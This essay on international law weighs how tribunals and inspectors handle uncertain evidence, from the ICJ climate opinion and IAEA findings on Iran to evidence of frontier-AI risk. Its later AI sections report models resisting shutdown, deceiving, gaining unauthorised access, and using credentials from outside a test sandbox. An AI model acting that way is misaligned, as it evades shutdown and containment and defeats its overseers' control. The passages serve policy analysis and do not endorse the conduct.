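In the Pulp Mills and San Juan River cases, the ICJ considered procedural failures separately from harm, and found no breach of the duty to prevent harm because harm had not been proved. Brunnée argues in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that this was a mistake, because the purpose of the duty is to act before harm occurs. She thinks the Court corrected it in its 2025 opinion, which says that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not" (para. 433). On her reading, a claimant needs to prove that harm occurred only if it wants compensation.

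Lowland could then win by proving a present risk and an inadequate response, an option that had seemed closed. Brunnée is probably right, but the opinion is less clear than she suggests. Four paragraphs earlier, the Court describes the wrongful act as conduct that breaches a state's obligations and does significant harm to the climate. It also takes its description of due diligence from the 2007 genocide judgment, which held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The Court did not have to resolve this problem in the climate opinion, because scientists had already established that the climate was suffering significant harm. A future court may still have to decide whether a careless state is responsible if no harm occurs.

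A claimant that proves a breach but no damage is entitled to only some remedies. The state at fault must stop the wrongful conduct and perform its duty, and a court may ask it to promise not to repeat the breach. The Court said a tribunal could order a government with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a better one. Upland might have to carry out the study it skipped, but it would not necessarily have to close the factory.

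Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the damage. In the climate proceedings, the Court rejected both the argument by some governments that nobody could ever prove such a link and the argument by others that judges should presume it. Scientists can often show that climate change contributed to a kind of event, such as a heatwave or a drought, but a claimant still has to show how far the damage is attributable to a particular state.

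An earlier compensation case shows how demanding this can be, even when the damage is small and local. After the ICJ found that Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland belonging to Costa Rica, Costa Rica asked for about $2.9 million for lost environmental goods and services. In 2018 the Court awarded $120,000. It valued the damage differently from Costa Rica and rejected some items because Costa Rica had not proved them, including the claim that the wetland had lost its ability to protect against natural hazards.

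Requiring causation only for compensation makes sense if the main aim is to change conduct before harm occurs. But a state that creates a risk may then pay nothing for years of carelessness, unless the harm occurs and someone can trace it to that state. The Court partly made up for this by widening the group of possible claimants. It held that all states have an interest in protecting the climate system, so a state that has suffered no injury may still ask another to stop breaching its duties, though it cannot claim reparation for itself. Before a harm occurs, there may be no injured state, so this rule could decide whether anyone can sue at all.

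### How much weight the opinions carry

None of the opinions from 1996, 2011, 2024 and 2025 binds any state. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) calls the label "non-binding" misleading, because the opinions explain what binding law requires and claimants in later cases will quote them. It adds that even a judgment between two states does not set a binding precedent for the next case. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar view in 2025, requiring "enhanced" due diligence on climate change. Tuvalu's delegate told the General Assembly that 141 states were in favour of a resolution on the ICJ opinion (UN Transcripts).

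This is impressive support, but a claimant still needs a court with jurisdiction, and an opinion does not supply one. The judges also did not have to apply their standard to a government defending itself. Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, says the Court read the Assembly's questions broadly and answered at a general level, which helped later lawmaking but left much open. She notes that Judges Tomka and Nolte both compared the opinion to the oracle at Delphi. Tomka was referring to a passage on whether states survive if the sea covers them, while Nolte was worried about whether people would take the opinion as encouragement to sue.

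The climate evidence was also unusually strong. The Court called the standard of care stringent because the nature of the risk was "indisputably established", and no government taking part contested the IPCC's reports. If the risk were contested, a claimant would have to rely on weaker parts of the law, such as the duty not to disregard plausible indications. No court has said how many scientists or what kind of study it takes to make an indication plausible. Lowland's model would presumably qualify, since competent hydrologists built it, but a single alarming paper might not.

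### Whether the duty covers AI

No international court has applied the duty of prevention to AI, but the duty would probably already cover some cases. If a company in Upland released an AI model that helped somebody create a plant disease, and the disease destroyed forests in Lowland, the harm would be environmental and the question would be whether Upland had taken proper care in regulating the company. It is less clear whether the duty would apply if the same model helped somebody shut down Lowland's hospitals.

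The best argument for including such cases is that the duty was not originally environmental. Corfu Channel concerned mines that damaged warships and killed sailors, and the rule it stated covers any act contrary to the rights of other states. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities also cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that Article 3 requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or at least minimise the risk. The articles expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, which describes the worst fears about AI rather well.

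Some of the reasoning in the climate opinions would also transfer easily to AI. Private companies build the most capable AI models, just as they produce most emissions, and a state would be responsible for failing to regulate them, not for everything they do. The duty to seek information would be especially valuable because the companies know far more about their models than the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

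The main legal objection is that customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, and the ICJ based its prevention duty on decades of environmental practice. Penelope Ridings, who chaired the sandeel arbitration, is now leading the International Law Commission's work on due diligence. The question posed in the summary of her lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast is whether the Court has opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular existing duties. If due diligence is only a standard of care, it can apply to AI only once someone identifies an underlying duty. In her first report, published in 2026, Ridings writes that due diligence as the ICJ interprets it does not become "all things to all people". Papadaki thinks the report does not yet identify clearly enough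 the factors that make due diligence objective.

Governments have already had this argument about cyberattacks, the closest comparison. They have broadly agreed that international law applies online, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* reports that the European Union issued a declaration, supported by several other states, that covers due diligence. But at the UN, due diligence in cyberspace has remained part of a voluntary framework. Late in five years of UN talks, Digital Watch also reports, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the draft text did not adequately reflect due diligence. If states have not accepted a binding duty to stop hackers operating from their territory, a court would have difficulty finding that they have accepted one for AI models.

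A general duty could also be too broad. Interest rates, subsidies and export bans can all harm other countries, but few people think each of them needs an impact assessment. The Commission dealt with this in 2001 by covering only activities that could cause harm through their physical consequences. The same limit would work fairly well for AI. It would cover an engineered disease or an explosion at a chemical plant, but not lost jobs and probably not election propaganda. It is less clear whether it would cover cyberattacks.

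Territory is a further problem. A factory stays in Upland, but a company there could train a model, run it on rented computers in a third country, and sell access to customers everywhere. If the company publishes the model, anyone can copy it, and Upland loses control of it. This objection is serious but does not rule out such a duty. It mostly shows that the duty would have to apply before release, while the state still has control over the model.

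A court might well accept a limited version of this duty for AI, in which a state must not knowingly let a company on its territory expose another country to grave physical danger. Corfu Channel supports such a rule, but that rule covers only dangers the state knows about. The environmental duty is useful against uncertain harm because it also requires a state to assess risks, look for information and respond to plausible indications of harm. Those requirements rest on environmental treaties and practice, and would be much harder to extend to AI by analogy. States that want them to apply to AI can adopt them expressly, just as the seabed regulations made the Rio Declaration's non-binding words on precaution obligatory.

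## How weapons inspectors reach findings

Under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, a technical body sends inspectors and reports what they find, and a political body, in which governments vote, decides what to do about it. Judges are seldom the first to decide whether a state has broken its obligations.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Agency's 35-country Board of Governors can report a government to the UN Security Council. Under the standard safeguards agreement, either side can take most disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over the Board's findings on whether a government may have diverted nuclear material to weapons.

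### Measuring the danger in advance

A government under full safeguards must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They do not have to predict whether the government will build a bomb. They plan their checks around the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

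| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA's estimates of how long a government would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. The estimates help the IAEA decide how often to inspect. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

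The Agency also sets targets for how likely its inspectors should be to detect a diversion. Suppose Upland, the state with the solvent factory, also stores highly enriched uranium in 200 sealed cans, each holding 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. It would have to empty ten cans to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors open 13 cans at random, they have about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. If they open 41, the chance is about 90 per cent. But if they open 41 cans and find them all full, they cannot conclude that Upland is 90 per cent likely to be honest, because that also depends on how likely Upland was to cheat in the first place. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group proposed the first numerical targets in 1977, and the Agency accepted them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

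Under this system, inspectors don't have to assess the risk of harm, as judges did in the river cases. They don't have to establish how likely a nuclear attack is, or whether 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is dangerous, because experts set that quantity before any dispute and it is the same for every government.

Inspectors can miss material that a government never declares. In another paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Patrick Roberts writes that the Agency appeared to meet its timeliness goals in four prominent cases while the countries involved pursued illegal nuclear activities. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the Agency began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

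### How doubt becomes a finding

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly and call on the state to remedy it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six states that the Board had reported by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He is surprised that the Agency still had no accepted definition of "non-compliance" or "diversion".

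The standard safeguards agreement aims to detect diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", because its drafters knew that inspectors were unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. Under paragraph 19, the Board may also report a state if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson thinks the Board should still apply the balance of probabilities, so it cannot assume that an unknown purpose is forbidden, and the Agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. This is a sensible protection for states, but paragraph 19 seems to require less proof, since inspectors can be unable to rule out a diversion that they think improbable.

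### The 2025 finding on Iran

In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. They spent the next five years asking how the particles got there. In a full assessment for the Board on 31 May 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. He also concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and that their whereabouts after that were unknown. The Agency could not tell whether the undeclared material had been used up, was now mixed with declared material, or was still outside safeguards.

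The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failure to co-operate fully since 2019 was non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and that the Agency's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It relied heavily on Iran's failure to give "technically credible explanations" and on signs that Iran had cleaned up sites before inspectors arrived. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025).

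The Board also noted Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which reached 440.9 kilograms by mid-June. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further to make a typical weapon. The NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent, so the Board expressed concern about the stock but did not treat it as a breach.

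Iran had already rejected Grossi's assessment in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran blamed sabotage for the particles, and said the Agency relied on forged documents from Israel and had no evidence of diversion to military use. It also argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015. The Agency had itself called the issues at two of the sites "no longer outstanding". But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) points out that the Agency distinguishes this from "resolved", so inspectors may stop pursuing a question without being satisfied by the answer.

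Sabotage would not easily explain why the Agency also found uranium missing from the accounts of a declared laboratory. Iran's complaint about procedure is more persuasive. It said that several allegations in the report were new and that the Agency had never raised them with Iran. If that is right, Iran had less chance to answer them than a party before a court would normally get. In the hormone dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body overturned findings partly because the panel had chosen its experts unfairly, but no appeal body reviews the IAEA Board's decisions.

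Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States followed on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended co-operation. A year later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant and could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any measure.

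Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Paragraph 19 applies equally to a government that hides its uranium and one whose tunnels another country has bombed, because the Agency cannot verify the material in either case. That may be reasonable for a rule meant to warn other governments, but it makes the finding much weaker as evidence of guilt. Iran's refusal to provide even a written account of its material is harder to excuse.

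### Reasonable grounds in Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. Its fact-finding mission in Syria established whether chemical weapons had been used, but had no mandate to say who had used them. In June 2018 the member states voted to create a team that could identify the attackers.

The team's third report, issued in January 2023, covered an attack that killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW (2023) found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings there, between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018. The investigators drew on 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and simulations of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. They also investigated other scenarios suggested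 by Syria and its supporters but found no concrete information to support them.

The OPCW called "reasonable grounds" the standard that international fact-finding bodies consistently use, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. The test is undemanding by judicial standards. At the International Criminal Court, it is enough for an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Douma evidence may well have met a higher standard, but the team did not have to say whether it did.

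Syria and Russia called the team illegal and refused to co-operate. Their supporters also cited documents leaked in 2019, in which an OPCW inspector who had worked on the earlier fact-finding mission argued that somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW's Director-General replied that the evidence did not support this view. The later team used simulations to address the question directly, which makes its finding more convincing. Still, the public learned of the disagreement through a leak, whereas a judge who disagrees with the majority can publish a dissent.

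The OPCW's Director-General also took the Douma findings to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In April 2021, the OPCW's members had acted on earlier findings without the Council, voting 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

### Inspections on demand

The chemical weapons treaty also allows "challenge inspections". Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

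The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stopping one takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would require at least 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. An evenly split council would let a chemical weapons inspection proceed but block a nuclear test inspection. Voting rules can therefore help settle doubtful cases, as the burden of proof does in court.

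No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably in part because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, even if the accused had moved the evidence. It may have time to do so, since inspectors can wait up to 108 hours between reaching the country and entering the site. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and may fear a retaliatory request to search its own military sites. Governments can use quieter methods, such as asking for clarification. After nearly thirty years without a request, the first would also look like a serious escalation. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Challenge inspections still appeal to treaty drafters, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,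 2025) lists them among the ways to find hidden AI chips.

### Missing weapons in Iraq

In the Danube and pulp mill cases, gaps in the evidence counted against the state that feared harm. Under a weapons treaty they tend to count against the accused state, because it has promised to account for its material and let others check. This is fair as long as an innocent government can explain the gaps, which Iraq could not do in 2003.

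After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. In November 2002 it gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and demanded a complete declaration of those programmes. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq's records left 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for, holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent. In February he said of unaccounted-for weapons, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that he could not exclude the possibility. In March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

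The American and British governments, which also relied on their own faulty intelligence, assumed that Iraq was hiding the missing weapons and invaded on 20 March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Searchers found only munitions from before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had kept poor records of the destruction and had lied about its programmes for years, so it could not prove before the invasion that the weapons were gone.

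A state's failure to account for its weapons is weaker evidence of guilt if innocent states would often fail too. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons, and that a guilty state would fail to account for them nine times out of ten. If an innocent state would fail only one time in ten, a failure raises the chance of guilt to 79 per cent. But if an innocent state would fail six times out of ten because it has lost its records, the chance rises only to 39 per cent. Inspectors therefore need to ask how good they should expect a state's records to be, as well as what is missing from them.

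Blix and ElBaradei described the uncertainty fairly accurately, and the error was mainly in how governments interpreted it. Requiring stronger proof from inspectors would not have prevented that error and might have stopped them from reporting real gaps. Treaties could protect against it better by specifying which responses each kind of finding permits. An unexplained gap could justify more inspections or a temporary suspension of the activity, while harsher measures would require positive evidence of a breach.

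A government can reject an accurate finding. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance, but the Security Council only called on it to co-operate. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

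## AI risk evidence and the agreements under discussion

No treaty obliges a state to limit or halt work on frontier AI. A state that feared a model being trained by a company in another state could sue only under general rules such as the duty of prevention, and only in a court with jurisdiction over both states. So far, governments have written one binding convention on AI, which deals with its effects on human rights, and a series of declarations.

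### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the binding text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Article 16 requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must consider how severe and how probable the effects are, monitor and document them, and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. They must also assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed, but only for uses that they themselves consider incompatible with those values.

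The convention is weaker on the dangers of frontier models. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it might not cover a model that escaped its developer's control during training. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the convention's conference of the parties, so neither side can take the other to court without its consent. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and no signatory ratified it in the first year.

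On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds, meaning agreed levels of ability that trigger a duty. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the statement as a call for binding oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the statement. The signatories did not propose any thresholds or say who would measure them, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The United States, China, Britain, France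 and Japan did not sign.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to proposing a treaty five days later. He told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and mentioned the IAEA as a possible model for a new institution. A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and its members agree on detailed duties later. Governments adopted the climate framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. After a similar gap, detailed AI duties would arrive around 2050. Balakrishnan thought it "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money companies stand to make.

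The newest text is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November by nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, even during training. The signatories also want early warning of "material precursor signals of serious harm", and the governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders. These are the right subjects for preventing future harm, but the companies promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistently with what they already do. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk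 limits.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. A tribunal could not enforce the declaration against the governments that signed, but it might treat the declaration's promises as evidence of what a careful government or company would do.

On AI safety, Washington and Beijing have mostly dealt with each other. In late September their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" on 19 November, and that Donald Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*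 that they had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

Two days after that summit, governments in Geneva failed to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), so the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American opposition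 as well. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

Under Geneva's consensus rule, one government could block the start of negotiations, whereas no single government can stop a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. States that want an AI treaty could negotiate outside the UN's consensus forums, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most frontier models.

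### The UN's scientific panel

The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Hungary faced much the same difficulty in its dispute over the Danube, and the ICJ counted the missing data against it. The panel does not advise governments on policy, but its account implies that waiting for better data can also be a mistake.

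The panel is confident about some facts. In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In April 2026 a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Other conclusions are much less firm. Studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the panel says the extent of this risk is poorly understood. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

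Those findings would probably count as "plausible indications of potential risks", the low threshold in the ITLOS opinion on seabed mining, but a lawyer who quotes carelessly could still lose a case. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said when the report came out that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. On its own, that statement shows only what the WTO's Appellate Body called theoretical uncertainty. A lawyer should cite the "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" that Bengio mentioned in the same sentence.

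The report may matter most as proof of what governments knew. At its launch, the UN Secretary-General said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His point was political, but knowledge also matters in law. Albania's responsibility in the Corfu Channel case depended on what it knew about the mines, and due diligence depends on what a state knows or should find out. After July 2026, a government would struggle to argue that it had not been warned about loss of control.

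The AI panel has less authority than the IPCC, the climate panel that guided the ICJ in 2025, partly because governments do not approve its findings. At the IPCC, member governments agree on the outlines of reports before the scientists write them and approve the summaries afterwards. A government that later disputes a summary is contradicting something it accepted. The AI panel had full discretion over its text, which represents a "broad consensus" of panel members, who need not endorse every point. This kept governments from weakening the findings, but it also means that none has accepted them. The General Assembly also limited the AI panel to non-military matters, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons.

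In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes three panel members responding at an event in New York. Joelle Barral, also an executive at Google DeepMind, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

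They were criticising people outside the panel, so their remarks do not show a split among its members. But a government defending itself in court would quote Barral, and the other side would point out who employs her. A tribunal could not easily appoint panel members as its own experts, because if a party attacked the panel's report, those members would be in the same position as Boisseau and Boobis in the hormone dispute.

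Bengio's distinction would help judges, because the law often treats known facts and extrapolations differently. The panel will have to draw it more precisely than it did in July, when it gave its main warnings without a confidence scale like the IPCC's. Its next annual report should inform the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

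### The evidence a tribunal would receive

Capability tests would supply most of the numerical evidence. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, based on how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

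Courts are too slow to keep up with figures like these. If the doubling continued, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year case, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. The judges would be ruling on models very different from the ones in the written arguments. Even in the four weeks ITLOS took to issue the tuna order, the horizon would grow by about a fifth.

A time horizon also measures a model's ability, which is only part of what makes it dangerous. A model that can work alone for 27 hours could run a long cyberattack or fix a long list of security flaws. According to the UN panel, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month before it began using advanced models. To infer harm from ability, a claimant has to make assumptions about who will use the model, what safeguards will hold and how well others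 can defend themselves.

Tests are much stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it won't. Suppose Upland's company puts a model through 1,000 trials and it never breaks its restrictions. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model handling a million tasks a day would break its restrictions about 3,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but the most capable models often suspect that they are being tested.

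Incident reports suit judges better because they concern events that have already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and companies that sell high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious ones. In the September Call, leaders stated that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A claimant could prove such an event with ordinary records.

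It is hard to use a small incident as evidence that a large one could happen. In the Pulp Mills case, the ICJ treated a day of excessive discharge as an isolated episode, and an AI company would say the same of one escaped model. Some incidents also go unrecorded, because nobody sees what happens on private computers running a model that anyone can download. The Paris signatories have not yet agreed how to classify incidents, so two governments could count the same year's incidents differently.

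The public learns much of what happens inside an AI company only from the company's own risk reports. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes one of the tests behind the rating. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

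A judge might reasonably trust the figures more than the rating, because the company itself decided what "low" means. The UN panel notes that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. But a company gains little by publishing that one of its models left the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States, the ICJ gave particular weight to officials' statements that were unfavourable to their own state, and the same reasoning could apply to a company's admissions. If judges rely heavily on such admissions, however, companies may publish fewer of them.

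A tribunal would probably give the least weight to expert estimates of catastrophe, although they would attract the most attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent within a decade but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero, according to Chen (2026), in *AI"末日论"被联合国专家驳斥*, an article in China's Global Times.

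Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years of AI and his employer's rating covers a single model today, so they don't contradict each other, though opposing lawyers would say they do. A claimant who relies on Hubinger therefore has to explain why a state should restrict today's work because of models that nobody has built. The best answer is that today's work is how people will build them, but that makes the causal chain longer.

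Hubinger and Huang's disagreement also differs from the one between the hydrologists in the river dispute, who could at least say which measurements would test their assumptions about the mud. An extinction estimate is a personal judgment that draws on many considerations, so there may be no single assumption to test. In the hormone dispute, George Lucier's estimate counted for little because he had not studied residues in meat himself. Hubinger does study how AI models behave, which makes him a better witness than Lucier on that point, but nobody has studied an extinction caused by AI. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in reassuring people.

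### AI compared with older dangers

| Danger | Past data | Agreed model | Can people undo the harm? | How fast the danger grows | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout | Years of measurements from earlier tests | Partly: scientists could measure doses but disputed the effect of small ones | No, although the radioactivity fades | With each test | The testing state, but also any country that measures its own air and food |
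| Southern bluefin tuna | Decades of catch reports, some of them false | No: rival forecasts of the stock | Usually, over decades, if fishing falls | Over years | Fishing fleets and their governments |
| Hormones in beef | Many studies of the hormones, few of residues in meat | Partly: scientists disagreed about whether a safe dose exists | Exposure can stop at once, but cancer may not be curable | Over years of eating | Drug companies, regulators and published research |
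| Climate change | More than a century of temperature records | Yes, in the main | Mostly not, for centuries | Over decades | Mostly public scientific bodies |
| Frontier AI | Tests and smaller incidents, but no catastrophe | No | A company can shut down a model it runs, but cannot recall one it has published | Over months | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |

Tribunals have dealt with a lack of past data before. Ireland had no accident record to cite for a plant that had not opened, and the dam at Gabčíkovo was unfinished when Hungary stopped work. AI is a harder case because it combines this gap with several others that judges have usually faced separately. Climate change may be nearly as hard to reverse as harm from AI, but scientists agree about it and publish their data. The tuna forecasts conflicted as badly as AI forecasts do, but judges could fall back on a quota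 that all three governments had once accepted. No government has ever accepted a limit on AI training that a tribunal could restore.

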